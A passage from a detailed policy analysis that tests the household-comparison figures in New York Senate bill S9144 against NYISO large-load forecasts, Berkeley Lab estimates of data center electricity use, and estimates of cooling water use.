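| 2031 | 2,173 | 16.4 | 33,190 | 165.6 |
| 2032 | 2,336 | 17.6 | 33,520 | 169.0 |
| 2033 | 2,484 | 18.6 | 33,870 | 171.4 |
| 2034 | 2,529 | 18.9 | 34,170 | 174.2 |
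| 2035 | 2,567 | 19.2 | 34,500 | 177.7 |
| 2040 | 2,585 | 19.3 | 36,100 | 201.9 |

Large loads are a small part of total demand but account for most of its forecast growth. Without new ones, NYISO expected the summer peak to be 100 MW lower in 2030 than in 2025, because efficiency programs and solar panels would more than offset other growth. New large loads were forecast to account for 2,101 MW (69 percent) of the 3,029 MW increase in the peak from 2025 to 2035.

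The 19.2 TWh forecast for large loads in 2035 is about 38 percent of what New York's residential customers used in 2024. It implies a load factor of 85 percent, a little above the 70 to 80 percent that seems reasonable for data centers in general. Forecast demand is also similar across seasons, at 2,567 MW in summer 2035 and 2,636 MW the following winter. NYISO evidently expects these sites to run at nearly the same level all year.

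The large load forecast almost stops growing after 2035. It reaches 2,585 MW in 2040 and stays there until 2055. New York is unlikely to go twenty years without a new data center or factory, so NYISO is probably counting projects it knows about and leaving out ones that nobody has proposed yet. That's sensible for the next few years, but it makes the later figures close to a minimum for the projects NYISO has chosen.

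NYISO also publishes a low case and a high case. In the low case, large loads, the economy, electric vehicles and electric heating all grow more slowly than in the baseline. In the high case, they all grow faster, and the forecast includes large load projects that the baseline leaves out. The statewide summer peak in 2035 is 31,130 MW in the low case, slightly less than in 2025, and 38,110 MW in the high case.

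Even in NYISO's high case, data centers would add far less than the bill's 9,000 MW. The 2035 peak in that case is 5,711 MW above the baseline peak with no new large loads, and the gap also includes demand from factories, extra electric vehicles and faster economic growth. The comparison is a little unfair, since the queue was much shorter when NYISO prepared these cases than when the sponsors wrote the bill.

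### What NYISO said in August 2025

In August 2025, NYISO said publicly that "roughly 2,500 MW to 4,000 MW" of the 6,055 MW then in the queue would be on the system by 2035. That is 41 to 66 percent of the megawatts requested, a much higher share than it forecasts now.

The range appears to run from the baseline to the high case. In a presentation, NYISO (2025) forecasts 2,567 MW by 2035 in its baseline and more than 4,000 MW in other scenarios. But the baseline includes the 466 MW of large loads that NYISO expected to be running in summer 2025, and much of that was not new demand from the queue. Without the 466 MW, the baseline is about 2,100 MW, or 35 percent of the requests.

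Six months before the bill, NYISO publicly expected about a third to two-thirds of the requested power to materialize within ten years. Applying those shares to the 9,469 MW of apparent data centers on the January list would have given roughly 3,300 to 6,300 MW. That would have been a defensible rough projection at the time, though optimistic about developers' projects, because NYISO's shares applied to an older queue with fewer new projects.

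### The 2026 forecasts

*Power Trends 2026*, which NYISO (2026) released on 9 June, reports a higher forecast and a much longer queue. NYISO now expects "as much as roughly 2,880 MW" of the requested load to be on the system by 2040, which is 23 percent of the 12,670 MW in the queue.

In the Gold Book a year earlier, NYISO forecast 2,585 MW for 2040, including sites already running. If the 2,880 MW also includes those sites, the forecast rose by 11 percent. But NYISO describes the 2,880 MW as new demand, which would make the increase 36 percent or more. Either way, the forecast grew much more slowly than the queue, which more than doubled between July 2025 and May 2026, gaining about 6,600 MW. The forecast rose by at most about a fifth of that amount.

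Every two years, NYISO carries out a Reliability Needs Assessment (RNA) to check whether the state will have enough power plants and transmission lines. *2026 RNA* (Popa and Burrell, 2026), a 23 July presentation of preliminary results, assumes about 2,700 MW of new large loads by 2036. This is consistent with the figure of 2,880 MW by 2040.

Of these figures, only the November figure of 1,700 MW separates out data centers. If it comes from the same forecast as the 2,700 MW, about 1,000 MW is left for everything else. Micron's chip factory could account for nearly all of that, since its two requests total 1,056 MW. At the 84 percent load factor that the 2025 Gold Book implies for new large loads, 1,700 MW of data centers would use about 12.5 TWh a year. That's a quarter of what New York households use, compared with the doubling in finding 3.

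NYISO raised its forecast for large loads but lowered its forecast for total electricity use. Popa and Burrell give the energy the state would lack both in megawatt-hours and as a share of forecast demand. Dividing the first figure by the second gives total demand of about 173 TWh in 2036, down from 182 TWh in the 2025 Gold Book. The likely reason is that NYISO now expects slower electrification. In 2025, it expected about three-quarters of homes to rely mainly on electric heating by 2050 and more than six million electric vehicles to be on the road by 2040. In its 2026 graphs, it lowered these to about half of homes and roughly four million vehicles.

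NYISO raised its near-term forecast of statewide summer peak demand from 31,648 MW in fall 2025 to 32,024 MW in the 2026 Gold Book, according to Sealander. Zone D, in the far north, accounted for 276 MW of the 376 MW increase, and its own forecast rose by 42 percent. Ten of the apparent data centers in the queue are in St. Lawrence County, in the same part of the state. One or two of them may explain the jump, because Zone D has less than 1,000 MW of demand and a single large site can change its forecast a lot.

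### The bill's figure beside the forecasts

The table lists the figures from the bill, the queue and NYISO's forecasts. For scale, the last column compares each figure with the 32,024 MW summer peak in the 2026 Gold Book. Data centers would not necessarily draw the full amount at the peak.

| Figure | Date | MW | Target year | What it measures | Share of summer peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYISO baseline forecast | April 2025 | 2,567 | 2035 | All large loads, existing and new | 8% |
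| Queue | July 2025 | about 6,055 | None | Requests for all large loads | 19% |
| NYISO public statement | August 2025 | 2,500–4,000 | 2035 | Large loads expected on the system | 8–12% |
| Queue, apparent data centers | January 2026 | 9,469 | None | Requests for data centers | 30% |
| S9144, finding 3 | February 2026 | more than 9,000 | None | Requests for data centers, worded as a projection | 28% |
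| Queue | May 2026 | 12,670 | None | Requests for all large loads | 40% |
| NYISO public statement | June 2026 | up to 2,880 | 2040 | Requested load expected on the system | 9% |
| NYISO reliability study | July 2026 | about 2,700 | 2036 | New large loads | 8% |
| NYISO data center forecast | November 2026 | about 1,700 | 2036 | New data center demand | 5% |

According to NYISO, the developers in the May queue wanted to connect by 2030. In its 2025 Gold Book, NYISO forecast that all large loads would total 2,005 MW in 2030.

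New York could not serve another 9,000 MW of demand today. That would raise the summer peak to about 41,000 MW, and the state's power plants had a combined summer capacity of 37,420 MW in 2026, so they would fall short even if they all ran at full capacity. The shortfall is a reason to worry about the forecast but also to doubt it, because developers can't run data centers without enough power. Many of the projects would have to wait for new plants, build their own or go elsewhere.

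### Why the smaller forecast is still a problem

New York's reliability rule allows the state to run out of power and have to cut customers off on an average of 0.1 days a year, or one day in ten years. Popa and Burrell found that the state would break this rule from 2033. The right-hand column below gives the extra supply the state would need to meet the rule, assuming that this supply is spread across the state and never breaks down.

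| Year | Expected days with a shortage | Extra supply needed (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 0.074 | None |
| 2033 | 0.115 | 225 |
| 2034 | 0.182 | 725 |
| 2035 | 0.290 | 1,175 |
| 2036 | 0.596 | 1,850 |

By 2036 the state could expect a shortage more than once every two years. On average, shortages would last about two hours a year and leave 1,823 megawatt-hours of demand unmet, or roughly ten millionths of the annual total. Most years would have no shortage, but a bad heat wave or cold spell could cause a serious one despite the small average.

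NYISO already assumes in these results that grid operators would use nearly every emergency measure they have. They would pay customers to cut demand, lower the voltage, ask the public to use less power, import power from neighboring regions and use part of their reserves. Without the imports, the state would break the rule in every year from 2027. NYISO also expects the emergency imports it can count on to fall from 3,500 to 2,500 MW by 2036.

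Large loads are only one of the causes. NYISO also counts about 2,600 MW of supply as at risk because the plants are old. Its model includes a plant in that group once it passes the age by which 95 percent of similar capacity had retired. The planned retirement of small gas plants owned by the New York Power Authority would remove another 517 MW. But the study also assumes that developers will add about 6,200 MW by completing proposed solar, wind and storage projects.

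The 2036 shortfall of 1,850 MW is smaller than either the demand from new large loads or the capacity of the aging plants. The state would stay within the rule if roughly 70 percent of the new large loads never arrived, and probably also if all the old plants kept running. Data centers are therefore one cause of the shortage, but not the only one. Their demand of 1,700 MW is nearly as large as the shortfall.

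NYISO found that no amount of extra supply in Zone D alone, in the far north, could solve the statewide problem in 2036. This is probably because the lines out of the area can carry only so much power. For the same reason, canceling a large data center there might free less power for the rest of the state than the data center would have used.

New York City and the lower Hudson Valley have a more local problem. A separate test checks whether the grid could withstand the sudden loss of a line or power plant. Under that test, the city would be about 130 MW short in 2031 and more than 1,800 MW short in 2036. The main causes are growing demand, the closure of the small gas plants and the age of others. None of the data centers on the January list is in the city. Large loads do contribute to overloading at two transformers, West Haverstraw and Oakdale, by summer 2031.

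Shortages could come sooner in some places. NYISO found in its quarterly studies that New York City could fail this test from summer 2026 and Long Island from summer 2027, mainly because owners want to close old plants there. Statewide, the summer reserve margin has fallen from 2,227 MW to 417 MW since 2018, according to *Power Trends 2026*. Plants with 4.4 GW of capacity have closed since 2019, while new plants and upgrades have added only 2.9 GW. The problem existed before most of the data centers applied. NYISO's 2025 draft ten-year plan listed the growth of large loads as one of three main strains on the grid, alongside old power plants and the difficulty of building new ones, according to the American Public Power Association.

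### Earlier shortages that disappeared

The 2026 results were preliminary. NYISO scheduled final approvals for October and November, and its last two assessments changed a good deal between their preliminary and final versions.

NYISO's preliminary results in July 2024 showed a shortage of 1 GW by 2034, according to *Reliability Needs Assessment (RNA)*, a page of coverage from the trade publication RTO Insider. The final version showed no shortage because NYISO had started treating some large loads as flexible, RTO Insider reported. NYISO assumed that these loads could cut their demand by about 1,200 MW at peak times.

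That assessment still found a problem in New York City, but an updated demand forecast removed it the following year. A preliminary finding in 2022 had also disappeared after NYISO revised its demand assumptions. NYISO argues that small changes in assumptions can now create or remove a projected shortage, and that planners should test several possible futures instead of relying on one baseline.

The 2024 shortage disappeared because of flexible customers, but it would be risky to expect that again. The *2025 State of the Market Report* found that most large loads now in the queue don't plan to cut their use at peak times. The new gap is also larger, at 1,850 MW instead of 1,000 MW. NYISO could still remove part of it by finding more flexible demand or by assuming that fewer projects go ahead. NYISO wrote in *Power Trends 2026* that even modest flexibility helps, but that planners must treat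 many of these sites as unable to cut back.

### Evidence that the forecasts are too high

New York has had few large data centers, so it has little experience with forecasts of this kind. Roughly 500 MW of large loads entered service in the past decade, and NYISO assumes more than five times that amount in its forecast for 2036.

PJM has many more data centers and has compared its forecast with actual demand. PJM (2026) lists data center demand by area at the July 2025 peak. The areas add up to about 7,735 MW, against a forecast of 8,167 MW, so the forecast was about 6 percent too high. In Dominion's territory, which includes the large cluster of data centers in Virginia, it was 12 percent too high. These errors are small, but the forecast was for the same year, when most of the sites were already running. A ten-year forecast that depends on unbuilt projects could easily miss by much more.

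In January 2026, PJM lowered its near-term forecasts of summer peak demand by 2,564 MW for 2026, 4,414 MW for 2028 and 1,630 MW for 2031, Power Magazine reported. It did so partly because of "improved vetting" of data centers and other large loads, but PJM (2026) also changed its economic and electric vehicle forecasts. It still expects strong long-run growth.

National forecasts show a similar pattern. The consulting firm Grid Strategies (2025) added up utility forecasts from across the country and found that data centers account for about 55 percent of the growth in peak demand expected over five years. It judged the data center share "likely overstated". When a developer applies to several utilities for a single project, the national total counts the same data center more than once, even though each utility's forecast may be plausible for its own area.

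Duplicate requests can inflate New York's forecast even if NYISO catches every one inside the state. A developer that applies in both New York and Pennsylvania will look equally serious in each until it chooses. NYISO reduces this risk by leaving most projects out of its forecast, but a developer with money, land and an approved study can still pick the other state. FERC's suggestion that developers disclose similar requests elsewhere would help.

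State policy could also slow the growth. NYISO prepared the 2026 Gold Book in the spring, before Governor Hochul's executive order in July, so its dates for individual projects may be too early. A one-year delay would affect a forecast for 2028 much more than one for 2036.

### Evidence that they are too low

Forecasters have also had to raise their numbers repeatedly. Grid Strategies found that the five-year growth forecast by utilities rose from 24 GW to 166 GW in three years. NYISO's increase for 2040, which ranges from 11 percent to at least a little over a third, is modest by comparison.

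A utility raises its forecast when it expects more demand than before, often because more developers have applied. These revisions are weaker evidence than they look, because they don't show that actual demand exceeded the old forecast. Metered demand is the best test, and PJM's was slightly below the forecast. Still, the revisions show that forecasters three years ago did not foresee how many data centers developers would want to build, and there's no strong reason to think they can predict the next ten years much better.

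NYISO's forecast levels off after 2035, which is a more specific reason to think it is low. Developers can plan and build a data center in a few years, so many sites that could be running in 2036 may not have applied yet. NYISO also said in 2025 that data centers can start up much faster than new power plants. A forecast based on known projects will tend to omit later ones, and the undercount grows with each year further out.

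The size of the queue adds to the uncertainty, because two or three of the largest projects would greatly change the forecast. If St. Lawrence Infrastructure 2 is a data center and its developer builds it at the full 1,935 MW, it alone would use more power than NYISO expects all new data centers combined to use by 2036. NYISO's charts show a wide band of potential large load demand above its baseline, and NYISO warns that many more proposals could advance quickly and connect within ten years.

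The near-term forecasts seem more likely to be too high than too low, because construction usually runs late and new sites take years to reach full demand. The forecasts for the mid-2030s could be wrong in either direction. NYISO has already left out most of the requests, so the usual criticism that data center forecasts rely too heavily on developers' claims applies much less to its forecasts than to the bill. But for finding 3 to be right as a projection for 2036, data center growth would have to be more than five times what NYISO expects. Even the top of NYISO's 2025 range, about 4,000 MW for all large loads, would be less than half of what finding 3 would require from data centers alone.

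## The 28 million households of electricity nationwide

The sponsors understated the household comparison in finding 2, though they overstated the one in finding 3. If data centers across the country tripled their electricity use, they would use as much as roughly 49 million households, not 28 million. The 28 million figure comes from an estimate for AI servers alone in 2028. Food & Water Watch later applied it to a tripling of all data centers, and the sponsors used nearly the same sentence.

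### The division

The earliest source for the number appears to be *A No Brainer*, a fact sheet Food & Water Watch published in March 2025, eleven months before the bill. The group wrote that AI in the United States could use around 300 TWh a year by 2028, enough for "over 28 million American households". That works out to about 10,700 kWh a year per household.

That is very close to the federal average the group cited. EIA's *Energy use in homes* puts the average household at about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which would make 300 TWh enough for 28.6 million homes. EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* gives 10,791 kilowatt-hours as the average amount sold to a residential customer in 2022, which would make it enough for 27.8 million. The sales figure leaves out power that homes get from their own solar panels. Both results are close to the group's 28 million.

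The 28 million households are average American ones, and New York households use much less electricity. For finding 3, Krueger's office used a New York figure of 576 kilowatt-hours a month, or about 6,900 a year. At that rate, the same 300 TWh would supply more than 43 million homes, so the household counts in findings 2 and 3 aren't comparable.

### The 300 TWh

For the 300 TWh, the group cited the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in California. On the cited page, the report projected that all servers, including conventional ones, would use about 240 to 380 TWh in 2028. The text gives no separate figure for AI servers in that year, although a chart splits the total by type.

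The fact sheet also cites *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), which Li, Yang and colleagues revised after the laboratory's report came out. They interpret the laboratory's projection as 150 to 300 TWh for AI servers. That seems about right, because it leaves 80 to 90 TWh for conventional servers, which used nearly 60 TWh in 2023. But 300 TWh is the top of that range, and readers of the fact sheet would probably take "around 300" as a central estimate.

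MIT Technology Review got a similar result from the laboratory's projections. It found that AI alone could soon use as much electricity as 22 percent of US households, according to Slashdot's *AI Set To Consume Electricity Equivalent To 22% of US Homes*. That is about 29 million of the country's roughly 130 million households.

### How Berkeley Lab builds its estimate

Few companies publish how much electricity their data centers use, so Shehabi and colleagues estimate it from the equipment. They start with market research on how many servers manufacturers ship to the United States each year. They then add up the shipments from recent years to get the installed base, the number of servers still running. They assume that servers last 4.4 years on average through 2019, rising to 5.7 years by 2023.

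Next they estimate how much power each type of server draws over a year:

average power = (operating power × share of time operating) + (idle power × share of time idle)

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, but servers rarely draw their full rated power. In tests, machines like this one averaged about three-quarters of it while training AI models. The laboratory assumed 70 percent (7.14 kilowatts) to allow for lighter work, and 20 percent (2.04 kilowatts) for an idle server. If the server trains models 80 percent of the time and idles the rest, its average power is 7.14 × 0.8 + 2.04 × 0.2, or about 6.1 kilowatts. Over a year (8,760 hours), it uses 53,600 kilowatt-hours, about as much as five average American homes.

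The last step adds storage and networking equipment, then multiplies by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total electricity to what its computing equipment uses:

annual electricity = sum of (installed base × average power × 8,760 hours) × PUE

The national average PUE was 1.4 in 2023, so cooling and other overhead added 40 percent to the electricity used by computing equipment. The 300 TWh figure for AI servers excludes overhead. Sites built for AI have less of it, about 14.5 percent by the laboratory's later estimate. Including it would bring the total to about 344 TWh, or the electricity used by 32 million households.

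Counting equipment avoids the duplicate requests that can inflate a queue, because a developer buys the servers for a project only once. The method is much weaker for forecasting, because someone has to guess how many chips companies will buy and how heavily they will use them. The main scenario in the laboratory's 2016 report had electricity use staying flat through 2020. The laboratory didn't anticipate the rise of AI, and its later estimates for 2018 to 2020 are above every scenario in that report.

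By this method, data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, not counting cryptocurrency mining. The projected range for 2028 is 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7 to 12 percent. At the low end, chip shipments fall back to an older, lower forecast, AI servers run less, and cooling is more efficient. At the high end, chip shipments are higher, AI servers run more, and cooling is less efficient.

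### How the tripling got attached

In the fact sheet, Food & Water Watch wrote that energy demand from AI servers and data centers would grow "up to threefold" between 2023 and 2028, and gave the 300 TWh figure for AI separately. A month later, the group's web article *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that this demand "may triple in the next five years" and presented the 300 TWh as following from that growth.

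The wording changed most in Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), a December letter to Congress that more than 230 organizations signed. The letter describes "a tripling of data centers in the next five years", after which data centers would use as much electricity as about 30 million households. The group's press release from the same day, *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), kept the older figures but applied them to "AI-supporting data centers".

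| Date | Document | What triples | Whose electricity | Households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Fact sheet | Energy demand, at most, from 2023 to 2028 | AI | Over 28 million |
| April 2025 | Web article | Energy demand, possibly, in the next five years | AI | Over 28 million |
| December 2025 | Press release | Energy demand, at most, from 2023 to 2028 | "AI-supporting data centers" | Over 28 million |
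| December 2025 | Letter to Congress | Data centers, in the next five years | Data centers | About 30 million |
| February 2026 | S9144, finding 2 | Data centers, as projected, in the next five years | Data centers | More than 28 million |

The sponsors probably took their sentence from the letter. Finding 2 repeats most of the letter's wording, and finding 8 follows the letter's sentence on water just as closely. Finding 4 in New York State Senate's *S. 9144--A* (2026), the amended bill, repeats the letter's claim that 56 percent of data centers' electricity comes from fossil fuels. If the letter was the source, the sponsors or their staff must have taken the 28 million figure from an earlier document.

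The result wrongly combines a projection for AI servers with one for all data centers. In the laboratory's high case, electricity use by AI servers grows about sevenfold, from a little over 40 TWh in 2023 to 300 TWh in 2028. The threefold growth is for all data centers. Tripling their 176 TWh gives 528 TWh, enough for about 49 million households at 10,700 kilowatt-hours each.

The bill's figure of 28 million households is closer to the added electricity than to the total, though Finding 2 appears to mean the total. Going from 176 to 528 TWh adds 352 TWh, about what 33 million households use in a year. The finding is still literally true, because the sponsors wrote "more" than 28 million households, and even the low end of the laboratory's range for 2028, 325 TWh, would supply about 30 million.

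"Projected tripling" is harder to defend. Berkeley Lab (2025) expected data center load to "double or triple by 2028", so tripling was the upper end of its projection. The projection was also for electricity use, not the number of data centers. A company can triple its electricity use by putting more powerful chips in the same number of servers.

### The June 2026 update

Four months after the sponsors introduced the bill, the laboratory published new estimates in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) kept the model but updated the shipments and several assumptions, and extended the forecast to 2030. Their main forecast, the reference case, uses what they consider the best available data. The 2025 and 2026 figures in the table below come from applying their growth rates of 22 and 29 percent to the 2024 total.

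| Year | Electricity (TWh) | Households at 10,700 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 192 | 18 million |
| 2025 | about 234 | 22 million |
| 2026 | about 302 | 28 million |
| 2028 | 464 | 43 million |
| 2030 | 649 | 61 million |
| 2030, low | 521 | 49 million |
| 2030, high | 843 | 79 million |

On these estimates, data centers are already using as much electricity as 28 million households in 2026, the year of the bill. The sponsors had warned that this would happen over the next five years.

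In the reference case, electricity use in 2030 is 2.8 times its 2025 level, so the sponsors' "tripling" in five years is now close to the central forecast. Measured from 2026, it slightly more than doubles by 2030, which may explain the doubling in the headline of Marshall (2026), *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*. The number of servers grows much more slowly, from 30.9 million in 2024 to about 49 million in 2030. AI servers make up nearly 40 percent of the 2030 total but use 84 percent of all servers' electricity.

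The new forecast for 2028 is near the middle of the old range, partly because some large revisions offset each other. Smith and colleagues added custom AI chips, such as Google's, which the 2024 report had left out. They also included newer chips that draw more power. But they lowered their estimate of the share of capacity that servers use when answering users' questions, from 40 percent to 20 percent by 2030. Engineers had told them that companies install enough servers for the busiest hours, so many sit idle the rest of the time. Under the laboratory's other assumptions, this change alone lowers such a server's average draw from 40 to 30 percent of its rated power.

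The laboratory had little measured data to check this assumption, which affects the total more than any other it tested. Raising both the workload and the idle power of these servers to 30 percent increases the 2030 total to 782 TWh. Cutting chip shipments by 15 percent lowers it to 578 TWh, and assuming that AI chips last four years instead of five lowers it to 590 TWh. The ends of the 521 to 843 TWh range combine all the low assumptions or all the high ones, which the laboratory considers unlikely to occur together. The range also leaves out shocks such as a shortage of grid power or a breakthrough in chip design, so the true uncertainty is wider.

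The reference case is probably too high because the laboratory had only worldwide shipment figures for custom chips and counted all of those chips as going to the United States. Chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, so the figures for 2028 and 2030 rely on analysts' forecasts of later purchases.

Other forecasts for 2030 vary widely. Smith and colleagues list about 430 TWh from the International Energy Agency and roughly 390 to 800 TWh from the Electric Power Research Institute. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports that the research firm BNEF, which also bases its forecast on chips, expects data center demand of about 118 GW in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033. The laboratory's 649 TWh is an average load of 74 GW, but supplying it would take about 148 GW of grid connections. BNEF's 2030 figure is therefore higher than the laboratory's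 if it measures average load, and lower if it measures grid connections.

A Harvard-led study estimated that 403 hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that serve cloud and internet companies, used 82 TWh in the twelve months from May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25*. That is about 43 percent of the laboratory's total for 2024, which also includes smaller sites and rented space. The two estimates are compatible, but the study can't confirm the total because it covers only hyperscale sites.

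The 148 GW figure is based on the assumption that data centers use, on average, half the grid capacity they request, because they reserve extra for backup and maintenance. Smith and colleagues caution that this ratio is poorly documented. If the ratio held for the 9,000 MW in finding 3, those data centers would use about 39 TWh a year, roughly three-quarters of what New York's households use.

The laboratory's reference case implies about 104 GW of new grid connections for data centers nationwide between 2024 and 2030. New York would have to attract almost 9 percent of that to reach its 9,000 MW. The state now uses between 3 and 4 percent of the country's electricity.

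## The 18.5 million households of cooling water

Finding 8, which covers the whole country rather than just New York, is the most exaggerated household comparison in the bill. At realistic rates, cooling AI servers that use 300 TWh a year would take as much water as roughly one to four million American households use indoors, not 18.5 million. The higher figure comes from applying one Arizona data center's summer rate to every AI server in the United States, all year.

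### From 300 TWh to 18.5 million households

Food & Water Watch did the calculation in the March 2025 fact sheet that also has the 28 million households of electricity. The group took the same 300 TWh for AI servers in 2028, the top of the projected range, and assumed that cooling uses up to 2.4 gallons of water per kilowatt-hour:

300 billion kilowatt-hours × 2.4 gallons = 720 billion gallons a year

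Spread over 18.5 million households, that is about 38,900 gallons each a year, or 107 gallons a day. The group didn't publish this divisor. In its endnotes it cites a recommendation by California state agencies on indoor water use, along with Census Bureau data, but gives no number from either. The inputs were probably California's standard of 42 gallons per person per day and an average household of 2.54 people:

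42 gallons × 2.54 people × 365 days = 38,938 gallons per household a year

720 billion gallons ÷ 38,938 gallons = 18.5 million households

This step is a reconstruction. It fits closely, but 41 gallons and 2.6 people would fit just as well. The divisor is more certain than the two numbers multiplied to get it, because the group cited the same sources when it equated another 580 billion gallons with 15 million households, which implies about 38,700 gallons per household.

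The 18.5 million figure assumes low water use for an American household, because it relies on one state's recommended level of indoor use rather than measured use across the country. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Water Usage in Data Centers* (2025) uses an Environmental Protection Agency average of 82 gallons per person per day at home. At that rate, 720 billion gallons would supply about 9.5 million households. The lower assumption therefore roughly doubles the count, but the 720 billion gallon figure is a much bigger problem.

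### A summer rate from Arizona

The 2.4-gallon figure comes from Li and colleagues, who wrote that data centers can evaporate about 1 to 9 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of server energy. Nine liters is 2.38 gallons, which Food & Water Watch rounded up. The low end of the range is Google's annual worldwide average, and the high end is for one large commercial data center in Arizona during the summer. Li and colleagues took the Arizona figure from a 2022 case study of hot, dry climates and cited it in a passage about cooling towers.

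They also listed the much lower annual averages that Microsoft reports for its own data centers. The average was 1.63 liters per kilowatt-hour in Arizona, less than a fifth of the summer figure. It was 0.95 in Washington State, 0.25 in Texas, 0.14 in Virginia and 0.55 nationally. Li and colleagues caution that Microsoft's rates are among the lowest in the industry and that a site with rented space could use several times as much. Three times Microsoft's national average would still be only 1.65 liters.

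Food & Water Watch correctly matched the rate to the 300 TWh, since both exclude the electricity used for cooling. It also gave the 720 billion gallons as a maximum, but it got that figure by multiplying the top of one range by the top of another. Using the bottom of both, 150 TWh and 1 liter per kilowatt-hour, gives 40 billion gallons, or the water use of about one million households.

The group's source already has a national projection, so this multiplication was unnecessary. Li and colleagues wrote on their first page that all US data centers together, counting conventional servers as well as AI, could consume about 150 to 280 billion liters of water (40 to 74 billion gallons) on site in 2028. The group's figure for AI servers alone is about ten times the top of that range.

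### What evaporation can do

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. At a site with a cooling tower, water carries the heat outside to the tower, where some of the water evaporates and removes heat, and the rest recirculates. Minerals build up as water evaporates, so after three to ten cycles the operator drains the remaining water and adds fresh water. When the water is of good quality, about 80 percent of what the site withdraws evaporates, according to Li and colleagues.

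Evaporating a liter of water absorbs roughly 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. If evaporation removes all the heat from the servers, each kilowatt-hour of electricity they use therefore requires about 1.5 liters of water, plus a little more for the heat from pumps and chillers. The Arizona rate of 9 liters is six times that, which is not normal for evaporative cooling, even in a desert summer. The site may have been losing water in some other way, or the 2022 study may have counted more than cooling water.

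Water use also depends on the weather, because a cooling tower evaporates more when the air is hot and humid. Many data centers cool with outside air when it is cool enough and need water only on hot or very dry days. Others use dry coolers, which work like a car radiator and use no water on site but usually need more electricity.

Even a desert site doesn't need cooling water at its summer rate all year. *Energy and water dynamics in data center cooling* (Karimi, Shinh and colleagues, 2025) modeled data centers in Phoenix hour by hour and found that outside air could do the cooling for 35 percent of the year if the operator kept the servers' cold air supply separate from the room's warm air. Adding outside-air cooling to water-cooled chillers, the type of system with the highest on-site water use, cut that use by 29 percent.

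### The national average

Shehabi and colleagues at Berkeley Lab put the average water usage effectiveness (WUE) of all US data centers at just over 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2023. They expected it to reach 0.45 to 0.48 by 2028, partly because more servers would use liquid cooling. At 0.48, the calculation becomes:

300 billion kilowatt-hours × 0.48 liters = 144 billion liters, or 38 billion gallons

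38 billion gallons ÷ 38,938 gallons = about 980,000 households

That is about one nineteenth of the bill's figure, with the same electricity and the same household.

The averages come from simulations of 18 combinations of building and cooling system, each run under 50 sets of operating conditions with weather from 965 stations around the country. The laboratory weighted the results by where data centers are and what cooling equipment they are likely to have.

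The laboratory warned that real sites probably do worse than its model, which assumes that cooling systems work as designed. It said this "is rarely the case". In some buildings, one air conditioner adds humidity while another removes it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* says that operators often keep rooms much colder than they need to, so the cooling towers use more water for no benefit.

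The laboratory was also unsure about systems that cool with outside air and add a mist of water on hot days. In its simulations, these systems hardly ever needed the mist. Some large operators report 0.1 to 0.3 liters per kilowatt-hour for similar equipment, much more than the model predicted. Assuming 0.2 liters would raise the average for hyperscale sites by 25%, from 0.32 to 0.40, but the national average would have to be 19 times too low for the bill's figure to be right.

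The laboratory's figures are not quite consistent. It estimated that data centers directly consumed 66 billion liters (17.4 billion gallons) of water in 2023. They used 176 TWh of electricity that year, but only about 126 TWh reached computing equipment, because cooling and other overhead added 40 percent. At the average WUE of 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour, 126 TWh gives 45 billion liters. Multiplying by all 176 TWh gives 63 billion, much closer to the published total. So either the total is almost 50 percent too high or the average WUE is about a third too low.

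The 2028 range that Li and colleagues quote has the same pattern. Multiplying the laboratory's projection for all data center electricity, 325 to 580 TWh, by 0.45 to 0.48 liters per kilowatt-hour gives 146 to 278 billion liters, almost exactly the 150 to 280 billion they quote. If the average WUE is the wrong number, correcting it would raise the estimate of 980,000 households to about 1.4 million.

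In finding 8, the sponsors wrote about a tripling of data centers rather than about AI servers, so the 2023 total can also be used to test that finding directly. Tripling 17.4 billion gallons gives 52 billion, which would supply about 1.3 million American households at the group's rate of indoor use.

### Do AI servers need more water?

The average for all data centers may be too low for AI. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) give a WUE of about 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour for AI data centers, nearly five times the 2023 average, in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a September brief for the Pacific Institute, a water research group. At that rate, 300 TWh would take 143 billion gallons, enough for 3.7 million households.

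They attribute the difference to the denser heat of AI servers. Density alone can't account for it, because a kilowatt-hour turns into the same amount of heat in any server, but the cooling systems can differ. A site would need about 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour if evaporation removed nearly all its heat year-round, so that rate seems high for a national average. The magazine Nautilus reports that the newest AI data centers are already more water-efficient than older ones.

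Cooley and Shimabuku took the 1.8 liters from *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025). That study estimates that AI servers across the country could have a total water footprint of 731 to 1,125 million cubic meters (193 to 297 billion gallons) a year between 2024 and 2030, depending on how fast the industry expands. The top of that range includes the water that power plants use, but is still less than half of the 720 billion gallons that Food & Water Watch gave for cooling alone.

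In April 2026, the group cited this study in its New York fact sheet as the source for the 71 percent share of indirect use, but kept the 720 billion gallon figure in the same section. If the remaining 29 percent of the study's total is direct use, it comes to 56 to 86 billion gallons, or the water used by about 1.4 to 2.2 million households.

The table shows how much the result depends on the rate. Every row is a national figure for 300 TWh of server electricity, divided by 38,938 gallons per household.

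| Liters per kWh | What the rate describes | Billion gallons a year | Million US households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | All US data centers, 2023 average | 29 | 0.7 |
| 0.48 | All US data centers, top of 2028 projection | 38 | 1.0 |
| 0.55 | Microsoft's US average | 44 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | Google's worldwide average | 79 | 2.0 |
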